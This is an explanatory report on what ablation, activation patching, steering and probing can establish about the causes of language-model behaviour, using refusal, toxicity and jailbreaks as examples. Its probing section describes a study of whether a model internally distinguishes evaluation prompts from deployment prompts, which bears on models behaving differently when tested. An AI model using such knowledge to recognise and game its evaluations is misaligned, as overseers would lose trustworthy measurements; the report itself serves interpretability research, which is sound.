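# Pathway and counterfactual claims about the causes of AI model behaviour: what each research design can identify

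## Two kinds of causal claim about a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text should follow, one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers set billions of numbers by training the program on examples, rather than writing its rules by hand, and the trained model does things nobody specified in advance, such as inventing a citation or declining a request. Researchers make two kinds of causal claim about why a model behaves as it does. A *pathway claim* states that influence on the behaviour runs through some mechanism, without stating how much. A *counterfactual claim* states how much the behaviour would have differed had one thing been absent or different.

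A user asks a chatbot for a joke about people from a certain country, and the chatbot refuses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for finding causes inside neural networks, opens with a similar question: did the refusal go through some concept of toxicity, or through a superficial correlate such as the mention of a demographic group? A pathway claim would be that the refusal ran through a part of the model that responds to nationality words. A counterfactual claim would be that if the user had asked for a joke about dentists, the chance of refusal would have been 10 per cent instead of 80 (the figures are invented).

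A pathway claim can be true while a similar-sounding counterfactual claim is false. Suppose the nationality part was active and pushed towards refusal, but another part, which responds to requests for mockery, pushed hard enough to cause the refusal by itself. The pathway claim about the nationality part is then correct, but an engineer who deletes that part to make the chatbot refuse less will find that it still refuses this request.

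### The basic techniques

A *component* is any part of a model that a researcher can single out and change. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between word positions, and neurons, each of which holds one number in the layer's calculation. The layers read from and add to a shared running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its probabilities for the next word from the final total. A component can also be a *direction*, a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. The *activation* of a component is the set of numbers it produces while the model processes a particular input, so the same attention head has one activation on the joke request and another on a request for a recipe. A component is a *mediator* between a cause and an outcome if it passes on the cause's influence to the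 outcome.

The least invasive technique observes the model's calculation without changing it. A researcher records activations on a thousand requests, labels each request as refused or answered, and trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. A probe that succeeds shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that later layers use it. An earlier part of the model might detect nationality words and drive both the activations under study and, by another route, the refusal. That earlier part would be a *confounder*, a third factor that drives both the supposed cause and the behaviour, so that they vary together without one causing the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability research should state its claims in the language of causal inference. They give confounding as the reason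 an accurate refusal probe cannot establish that the activations influence refusal.

Other techniques interfere with the calculation. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average over many inputs or its value on another input. *Activation patching* replaces the activation with its value on a second prompt, which the researcher chooses deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, a shift identifies components that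 deal with the landmark's identity. Using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the second prompt would instead identify components that deal with language.

*Steering* adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations while it runs. If adding a direction makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests, the researcher has a way to induce refusal. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because the direction may mix several concepts and may work through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation does not use.

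### Two components that each suffice

The two claims differ even in a model with only two components, A and B. On the prompt in question, each contributes 1. The model outputs 1 (refuse) if the sum is at least 1, and 0 (answer) otherwise.

| A writes | B writes | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the intact model. Removing A lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so A's counterfactual contribution in the intact model is 1 − 1 = 0. With B off, however, switching A on changes the output from 0 to 1, so there is a working route from A to the output. The same holds for B. A researcher who removes one component at a time will therefore conclude that nothing in this model causes the refusal, although removing both eliminates it.

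Heimersheim and Nanda describe this structure as an OR gate and use it to show that the direction of a patch matters. Components A and B both write 1 on an original prompt and 0 on an altered one. Giving A its altered value while everything else runs on the original prompt (noising) doesn't change the output. Giving A its original value while everything else runs on the altered prompt (denoising) fully restores the output. With a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the model is an AND gate, so removing either component destroys the output and restoring either one alone has no effect. Removing each component separately from the AND gate lowers the output by 1, for a total of 2, even though the original output was only 1. In the OR gate, each removal lowers the output by 0. The effect of removing one component therefore doesn't generally equal its share of the credit for the output.

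Real models give graded outputs, which weakens this result but doesn't eliminate it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers two neurons whose joint effect on a later component flattens out, as on the upper plateau of an S-shaped curve. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6s)), where s is the sum of A and B. The probability is 0.9999 with both on, 0.953 with one on and 0.047 with neither. Removing A lowers it by about 0.05 when B is on and by about 0.91 when B is off. Many studies keep only components whose effect exceeds some minimum, and they could still miss A.

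How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model, and that when several components push the same way, their effects usually add up, so each one remains detectable. There is better evidence for cases where a backup component compensates after another is ablated. The toy model is an extreme case, but it shows that a removal effect of zero does not refute a pathway claim.

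### A component that never varies

The opposite mismatch is also easy to build. Suppose component S writes 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, component C writes 5 on every request, and the model refuses when the sum is 6 or more. The intact model refuses harmful requests (1 + 5 = 6) and answers harmless ones (0 + 5 = 5). Setting C to zero lowers the sum on harmful requests to 1, so the model never refuses. By this test, C has the largest possible effect on refusal, even though it carries no information about the request.

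Mean ablation gives a different answer. C is 5 on every request, so replacing it with its average changes no output, and neither does patching in its value from another prompt. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, these replacements delete the information that varies across a set of inputs and preserve whatever is constant. A researcher who wants to know how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones should prefer them, because they correctly identify S and not C. Zero ablation is the relevant experiment for someone who plans to delete C from the model to save computing time.

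However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task may also push later, relevant components outside their normal range of activations, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). In that study's experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components in the reduced model to maintain good performance.

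Replacing a component's value with its value from another prompt can push a model towards a wrong answer as well as remove information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels and one component on which everything depends. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output is 50–50. If the component is given its value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label. The error, measured there as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct and the actual probabilities, is log 2 (about 0.69) for the 50–50 output and infinite for the confident wrong one. Both interventions are called ablation, so a claim about what would have happened "had this component been absent" is incomplete until the researcher states what replaced it.

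### How much a pathway claim asserts

Pathway claims vary in strength. The weakest is that some change to the component, in some state of the rest of the model, alters the output through the stated mechanism. For A in the OR gate, switching A on and off once while B is off is enough to show this.

A stronger claim specifies what share of the effect goes through the route, for example that the nationality part carries 60 per cent of the effect of the word "Belgian" on refusal. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) lists what fraction of the effect of X on Y is due to the mediator Z among the questions that causal models make it possible to answer. A share requires a counterfactual comparison as well as a route, and the OR gate shows that this comparison may have no unique result. If both components start off, whichever is switched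 on first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each component half, but that split comes from the decision to average.

The strongest claim is that the route is the only one. To support it, a researcher has to rule out every alternative. The claim is false for the OR gate, because B can produce the output without A. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability papers often make this claim without enough evidence. Researchers find a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform a task, show that it reproduces the behaviour, and then call it "the" circuit, although a different set might reproduce the behaviour equally well. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".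 They concede that these verbs may only be habits of the field, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

### Pearl's three levels

The techniques above answer different kinds of question, and Pearl provides the standard way to sort them.

| Level | Pearl's example | The same level for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Do certain activations go along with refusal? |
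| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | On this one prompt, would a different activation have led to a refusal? |

Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where x occurred. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. The counterfactual level concerns P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Probing gives evidence about association, while ablation, patching and steering give evidence about intervention.

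Evidence from one level does not in general answer questions at a higher level. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved a precise version of this for almost all causal systems. The confounded probe shows how evidence of association can fail to establish the effect of an intervention. The gap between intervention and counterfactual is less obvious. Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 prompts, and still refuses 500 after an ablation. The ablation may have changed no responses, or it may have turned all 500 refusals into answers and all 500 answers into refusals. The average effect is zero in both cases, so it does not reveal the effect on any single prompt.

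As Pearl notes, nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. With a model, a researcher can run the same prompt again with one component changed and any random choices held fixed. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can compute any causal fact about it, and someone who has a model's parameters does, in a sense, know its mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a re-run alone can't settle every counterfactual claim. It shows what the output would have been if component 40 had written zero on this prompt. To establish what would have happened if the model had not registered the request as mockery, a researcher must first show that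 component 40 carries this concept and nothing else, and must specify what stays fixed when the concept is removed.

Pearl uses "counterfactual" more narrowly than this report does. "Ablating this head lowers refusals by 30 percentage points on average" is a counterfactual claim in this report's sense because it gives the size of a difference, but it belongs on Pearl's intervention level. His counterfactual level covers claims such as "This refusal would not have happened without this head".

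### Dependence and production

Philosophers discussed cases like the OR gate long before language models existed. In *Causation*, David Lewis (1973) defined causal dependence for events that both occurred. Event e depends on event c if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. He held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. For Lewis, c is a cause of e whenever a chain of dependences leads from c to e, even if e would have occurred without c. He used chains because he took causation to be transitive, and dependence is not always transitive.

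Even if a researcher has confirmed each arrow in a causal diagram separately, the first element may have no effect on the last. Mueller cites a well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have walked on unharmed. Similarly, one neuron in a network can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output.

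Lewis's chain does not make component A a cause either. The output depends on the sum being at least 1, but when B is on, the sum is at least 1 with or without A, so the chain breaks at its first link. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall describes the same problem with two rock-throwers. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw or on any later point in her rock's flight, yet her throw clearly broke the bottle.

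Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations, *dependence* and *production*. Dependence is the relation Lewis defined. In production, one event helps to bring about another, and Hall ties this to a continuous series of causes between them. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering doesn't depend on it. In Hall's example of dependence without production, Suzy flies a bomber while Billy, in an escort fighter hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down. Her bombing depends on what Billy did, but nothing passed from him to her or to the target. Michael Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, instead proposes a single underlying causal reality with two levels of talk about it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, judges that no existing account reduces causation completely and that several of them mark out useful concepts.

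Counterfactual claims about a model are claims about dependence. Pathway claims resemble claims about production but cover more cases. Suppose component D suppresses component E, which would otherwise have blocked a refusal. D is like Billy in his fighter, because the refusal would disappear without D even though D adds nothing to the refusal itself. Hall would deny that D produces the refusal. But D's influence does travel along the network's connections, first to E and then to the output, so a researcher who reports that route has made a correct pathway claim.

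## What must be assumed before a cause is identified

A researcher who reports that component D works by suppressing E needs evidence that rules out other explanations of the same results. How much evidence is needed depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity the study is trying to measure. An example is the drop in the refusal rate on a specific set of 1,000 prompts when a researcher sets D to zero. D's "role in refusal" is not an estimand, because no single number would describe it.

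Evidence *identifies* an estimand if, together with stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible value for that estimand. Joshi and colleagues explain this through the *equivalence class*, the set of hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart with the experiments available. If every hypothesis in the class gives the same value for the estimand, the evidence identifies the estimand, even if the researcher doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

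Take the OR gate again, in which A and B each suffice for refusal. A researcher has run the model intact and with A removed, and it refused both times. B was on in both runs, so the researcher has learned nothing about what happens when B is off. Four models fit the results:

| Model | Output with only A on | Output with both off | Effect of A when B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
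| Only B matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A blocks refusal when B is off | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two runs identify the effect of A while B is on, because it is 0 in all four models, but they don't identify the effect of A while B is off, which could be 1, 0 or −1. No number of repeats of these runs would identify it, but two new runs with B off would. Without new runs, the researcher can still narrow the possibilities by assuming that A never prevents refusal. This assumption rules out the model in the last row, so the effect must be either 0 or 1.

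### The refusal example, level by level

Joshi and colleagues apply these ideas to refusal at each of Pearl's levels. Let h be the activations at one layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

At the level of association, a study tests whether P(y | h) differs from P(y). Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of all prompts but 90 per cent of those that strongly activate a certain direction in the layer (invented figures). This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes or represents refusal, because the equivalence class still contains models whose later layers ignore the direction.

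At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites h with a fixed value h̃, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares P(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate. If refusals rise from 30 to 70 per cent, the result rules out causal models in which the layer has no influence. The researcher may then say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since another layer might serve the same function, or that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

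The counterfactual level starts from one recorded event. For example, suppose a jailbreak succeeded on prompt x₀, with activations h₀ and a harmful answer y₀, and a researcher wants to know what change to h₀ would have made the model refuse. Answering this question supports a claim about that one run. Extending the claim to other inputs requires a structural model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others.

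Evidence may therefore be insufficient for a claim because it comes from too low a level, or because it comes from the right level but still leaves too large an equivalence class. More interventions of the same kind may not fix either problem, so it matters which one a study has.

### What a re-run settles

Joshi and colleagues require controlled supervision for most counterfactual claims, roughly meaning data in which someone has varied a known concept. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with seven billion parameters responds when researchers remove one of its layers. They note that the causal model of a neural network is known with complete certainty, down to the individual parameters, which seems to make controlled supervision unnecessary. In their formal description, the prompt is an exogenous variable, set by something outside the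 model. The activations and outputs are endogenous variables, which follow from the prompt through fixed functions. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant.

Joshi and colleagues describe three steps in the standard procedure for computing a counterfactual. *Abduction* means inferring the background conditions that produced the observed event, *action* means changing the variable of interest, and *prediction* means working out what follows with the background conditions held fixed. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what the model would have written if layer 5 had taken the activation it has on "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the action step.

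In McGrath and colleagues' description, the prompt is the only background condition. The researcher already has it, so there is nothing left to infer by abduction. Prediction consists of running the remaining layers. A re-run therefore seems to complete all three steps of a counterfactual (abduction, action and prediction) for a named activation on a fixed prompt, provided that the researcher also holds fixed any random draws used to choose words. Joshi and colleagues leave room for this, since they list as an open question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual.

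But an answer can be certain and still give us almost no information. Suppose "the activation at layer 5" means the whole running total at every word position. After the swap, the later layers receive exactly what the Colosseum prompt would have given them, so the model must give its Colosseum answer. The same would be true at layer 4 or 6. The counterfactual claim is correct, but it gives no reason to think layer 5 encodes location.

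McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a network's inputs and outputs have an obvious meaning but its parameters do not. They also say that the right unit of analysis is unclear, and that the whole layers they ablated are probably too coarse. Even complete knowledge of the network's arithmetic would not show which concept, if any, an activation stands for, and neither would re-running the same prompt with changed activation values. Joshi and colleagues describe a direction that separates honest from dishonest statements in a set of examples. If the honest statements were also more formal, the same results would fit the label "formality" equally well. Only examples in which honesty and formality do not occur together, such as informal honest statements, can distinguish the two labels.

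The result of a re-run also holds only for one prompt, and an average over a test set holds only for prompts like those in the set. Applying either result elsewhere requires assuming that whatever produced the effect works the same way there. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where such an assumption failed, including edits to a model's stored facts that reverted when someone paraphrased the question. The theory of *transportability* in causal inference states when an effect found in one setting can be carried over to another, but Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability research has mostly not adopted it.

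### The intervention has to be specified

A question about a concept's effect may have no answer until someone specifies how the concept would change. In *Does Water Kill?* (2016), the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that one cannot coherently ask whether obesity causes death without specifying an intervention on obesity, including its means and the period it covers. A person might lose 20 kilograms through exercise, surgery or a wasting disease, with very different effects on the risk of dying. These are different causal questions, and a statistical method cannot determine which one the researcher means.

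The underlying condition, *consistency*, requires that the outcome observed in people who had a treatment equal the outcome they would have had if someone had assigned them that treatment. If "not obese" covers both a person who took up running and a person with cancer, there is no single assigned treatment to compare with.

To test whether a model refused a request because it registered the request as mockery, a researcher could remove the mockery by changing "joke" to "fact" in the prompt, subtracting a direction from the activations or zeroing a component. Suppose the chance of refusal falls from 80 per cent to 10, 45 and 78 per cent respectively. These results don't contradict each other, because they are values of three different estimands, and the phrase "the effect of mockery on refusal" doesn't specify which one is meant.

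Interventions on activations meet Hernán's demand better than most interventions in medicine do. "Write zero to component 40 at every word position" is exact, and anyone with the model can repeat it. The connection between that instruction and the word "mockery" remains vague. A researcher can make this connection less vague by publishing the rule used to change the concept and asking people to check a sample of the altered prompts for cases where the mockery survived or something else changed with it. This still relies on judgement, but other researchers can see and dispute that judgement. The vagueness also matters little when every reasonable way of removing the concept gives much the same result.

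### Many circuits in one network

Several explanations may remain possible even when the intervention is exact and the set of inputs is fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

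Many combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR. One is "at least one input is on, and not both", and another is "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas up to three operations deep. They then asked whether the usual tests of an explanation would single out one algorithm and one location for it in a network.

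In one study, researchers looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork by itself, with all other neurons and connections deleted. They found 85 that reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

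They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches that also met a minimality condition, and both algorithms had perfect matches. The tests therefore did not identify which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

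As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit figures are also lower bounds, because the researchers checked only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the components. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal match.

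These numbers can't be taken as estimates for language models. XOR has only four basic inputs, and a circuit passes if it gives the right yes-or-no answers to them, which is much easier than reproducing a language model's probabilities over thousands of words. Under the paper's definitions, adding one idle neuron to a circuit also creates a second explanation. This inflates the count but doesn't affect the more troubling finding that two different algorithms both passed.

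The evidence about scale is mixed. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. A language model performs far more tasks, which might leave less room for rival explanations, but it is also far larger. The researchers also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, but if those contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. However, the part they searched had only three neurons per layer, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

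Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is to prefer the sparsest circuit, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and sparsity did not single one out in their experiments. Another is to adopt stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for whatever it omits. Uniqueness may also be too much to ask, since physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. A further reply is that the problem might disappear in large models, but they answer that someone would have to show why. Nobody has shown that the problem persists in large models either.

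This is consistent with the certainty that McGrath and colleagues describe. All 85 circuits sit inside one network whose every parameter is known. For each circuit, deleting the rest of the network leaves XOR intact, but this test can't establish that the network normally computes XOR through that circuit alone.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

If a perfect score is compatible with 85 circuits, a researcher who claims to have found the mechanism must be relying on something besides the score. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should say what it is. They list three assumptions behind activation patching:

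- *Circuit completeness*: the components under study account for all the causal pathways to the behaviour.
- *Pathway exclusivity*: the patch does not switch on a parallel route that was dormant in the intact model.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the measured quantity reflects the behaviour of interest.

A study of the OR gate that patches only A violates the first assumption. The third fails if a researcher measures refusal by the probability that the reply begins with "Sorry" and the patched model refuses in other words. A researcher can claim that a certain patch changed a certain metric by a certain amount on certain prompts without assuming completeness or exclusivity. Both are needed to claim that the behaviour runs through these components and no others. Many papers also need an assumption that is not on the list, that the result holds on prompts outside the test set.

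Lin and Liu examined how often such assumptions were disclosed in ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features), probing, and matching networks to algorithms. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have falsified an assumption, and three included a partial check of how sensitive their results were. Five treated a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without separately stating their assumptions. Three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation and identification separate.

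A second audit covered 30 papers and used two human coders. Lin and Liu again report no dedicated sections, and they count 19 to 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders.

The audits establish less than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose their ten papers deliberately, had one person code them, and say the sample cannot show how common the problem is. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not tell whether the full texts had sections on assumptions. The count of zero out of 30 therefore mainly describes the abstracts.

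The coders also agreed little on the most important question. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted validation for identification. Lin and Liu take the first figure as support for their proposal, because coders would easily recognise clearly stated assumptions, but an unclear coding scheme would produce the same disagreement.

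The pilot study of claim wording by Joshi and colleagues has a related weakness. Language models graded the claims, and humans checked some of the grades. The share of claims that could be read as too strong fell from 53.5 to 47 per cent when the researchers stopped counting cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to name its identification strategy, number its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and say what would follow if an assumption failed. They answer the objection that such rules are premature by pointing out that the rules prescribe no particular causal framework and ask only for assumptions that the experiments already depend on. They concede that authors might paste in boilerplate, and propose that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and possible falsifiers, which leaves a good deal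 to the reviewers' judgment.

### Methods that work without identification

A more basic objection is that interpretability is engineering, and an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a model. Lin and Liu reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language, so an engineering paper can avoid them by describing its results in other terms. Méloux and colleagues take the objection more seriously and accept that someone with purely practical goals may not need a unique explanation.

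That position is reasonable for interventions the engineer has already tested, but less safe for new ones. In the OR gate, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B predict the model's ordinary behaviour equally well, but they predict different effects from deleting A.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar reply to researchers who judge interpretability methods by success on practical test tasks. They argue that success on a test task is informative about a further goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed, and they attribute this to training data that did not determine which features would carry over. They acknowledge that extensive testing under varied conditions partly solves the problem. They leave to future work whether their framework can predict such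 failures.

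## Associations inside the model: probes and confounding

A probe is one of the cheapest ways to connect a model's activations to a property of interest, because the researcher only has to record activations and fit a classifier to them. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to separate evaluation prompts, which test a model's abilities, from deployment prompts, which come from people who want help with something. Devbunova ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters, on each prompt and saved the residual stream at the last word position, a list h of 4,096 numbers. A probe of this kind computes

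P(evaluation | h) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, with a penalty for large weights. The model's own parameters don't change. The weights w form a direction in activation space, so a researcher can also use them for steering.

The probe's accuracy on new prompts needs to be compared with a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained a probe on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The probe identified names of people, places and so on with 93.5 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1 per cent. Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe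 gives a randomly chosen evaluation prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering is 1.

Probing estimates how well a given type of classifier can predict a label from a given set of activations, on prompts like those in the test. Joshi and colleagues call this decodability. Decodability depends partly on what the classifier can learn by itself. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which probes beat chance at predicting linguistically meaningless labels, which a model is very unlikely to use.

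### A topic that drives both

Suppose a researcher records one neuron's activation on 2,000 prompts, half about politics and half about cooking, and notes which replies are toxic (the figures are invented). The neuron responds to political vocabulary but has no effect on toxicity. Political prompts get more toxic replies for other reasons.

| Topic | Neuron | Prompts | Toxic replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
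| Both | Active | 900 | 162 | 18.0% |
| Both | Inactive | 1,100 | 58 | 5.3% |
| Politics | Active | 800 | 160 | 20.0% |
| Politics | Inactive | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| Cooking | Active | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Cooking | Inactive | 900 | 18 | 2.0% |

In the pooled rows, toxic replies are more than three times as common when the neuron is active, and the neuron's activity predicts toxicity with an AUROC of 0.66. Within each topic, toxic replies are equally common whether or not the neuron is active, and the AUROC is 0.5, so topic confounds the pooled association.

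To adjust for topic, the researcher can calculate the rates the active and inactive groups would have with the same mix of topics. If half the prompts in each group were political and half were about cooking, both groups would have a rate of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 per cent. *Inverse propensity weighting* gives the same answer by weighting each prompt by 1 divided by the share of prompts on its topic that have the same neuron state. The neuron is active on 80 per cent of political prompts and 10 per cent of cooking prompts, so each active political prompt counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 prompts and each active cooking prompt as 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted active group then represents 1,000 prompts on each topic.

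Both calculations identify the neuron's effect only under two assumptions. There must be no confounder besides topic, such as an insult in the prompt that both activates the neuron and provokes a toxic reply. Each topic must also include cases where the neuron is active and cases where it is inactive, a condition called *positivity*. If the neuron were active on every political prompt and no cooking prompt, we could not compare active and inactive cases within either topic.

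### Adjusting for topic in real models

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) tried to make this kind of adjustment in two small language models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini. They studied MLPs, the blocks of neurons within each layer, of which Bloomz has 25 and Phi-3-mini has 33. In their causal graph, the prompt affects the toxicity of the reply both through a given MLP and by other routes, and the topic affects both the prompt and the toxicity.

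They set out to estimate the average indirect effect. For two prompts, this is the change in toxicity from patching the unit's activation on the second prompt into a run on the first. They estimated it from ordinary runs, without patching, using a version of the weighting above that prevents a few prompts from receiving very large weights.

Bloomz and Phi-3-mini completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5 per cent of Bloomz's replies and 5.2 per cent of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. An algorithm sorted the prompts into three topic clusters. After adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across the MLPs in both models, especially Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears without the adjustment. They show the change as flatter curves but don't quantify it.

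This is weak evidence about where toxicity comes from. The clusters differed little in toxicity (8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 per cent for Bloomz), so topic as measured could explain only a modest association. The researchers acknowledge that positivity is also doubtful, because a prompt completely determines its activations. They reduced this problem by compressing prompts and activations to 25 numbers each. They call the experiments preliminary and leave the obvious check, disabling the units they identified to see whether toxicity falls, for future work.

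The graph's arrow from topic to toxicity is open to question. A language model's only input is the prompt, so the topic can't influence the reply by a separate route. The arrow makes sense only if it represents details lost in compressing the prompt, or a tendency of GPT-4 to rate some topics more harshly.

Overwriting the unit's activation would break the link between topic and unit without any statistical adjustment. Fotouhi and colleagues object that activation patching doesn't remove the influence of topic. They are right if the two prompts differ in topic, because the patch then transfers the topic too. Choosing prompts on the same topic largely avoids this problem.

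### A probe that learned the format

Devbunova's experiment is an example of a confounded probe. Evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks and have lettered options or set templates. Deployment prompts are usually conversational, so a probe can separate the two sets by layout alone. Devbunova tested this by having another model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions, and by taking casual prompts from a dialogue test set. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation.

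| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests only | Trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. It still classified almost all user requests as deployment when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, so it was not relying on formal language.

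Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the real distinction, because its training data no longer tied format to purpose. However, removing one correlation from the training data can leave other confounders in place. The four test sets came from the same sources as the training data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. It also labelled as deployment all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models.

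### From reading a property to removing it

Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode by removing that property from the model's activations, a method called amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then delete the directions the probe relies on from the activations. They train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then put the altered activations back into the model and measure how well it still predicts words.

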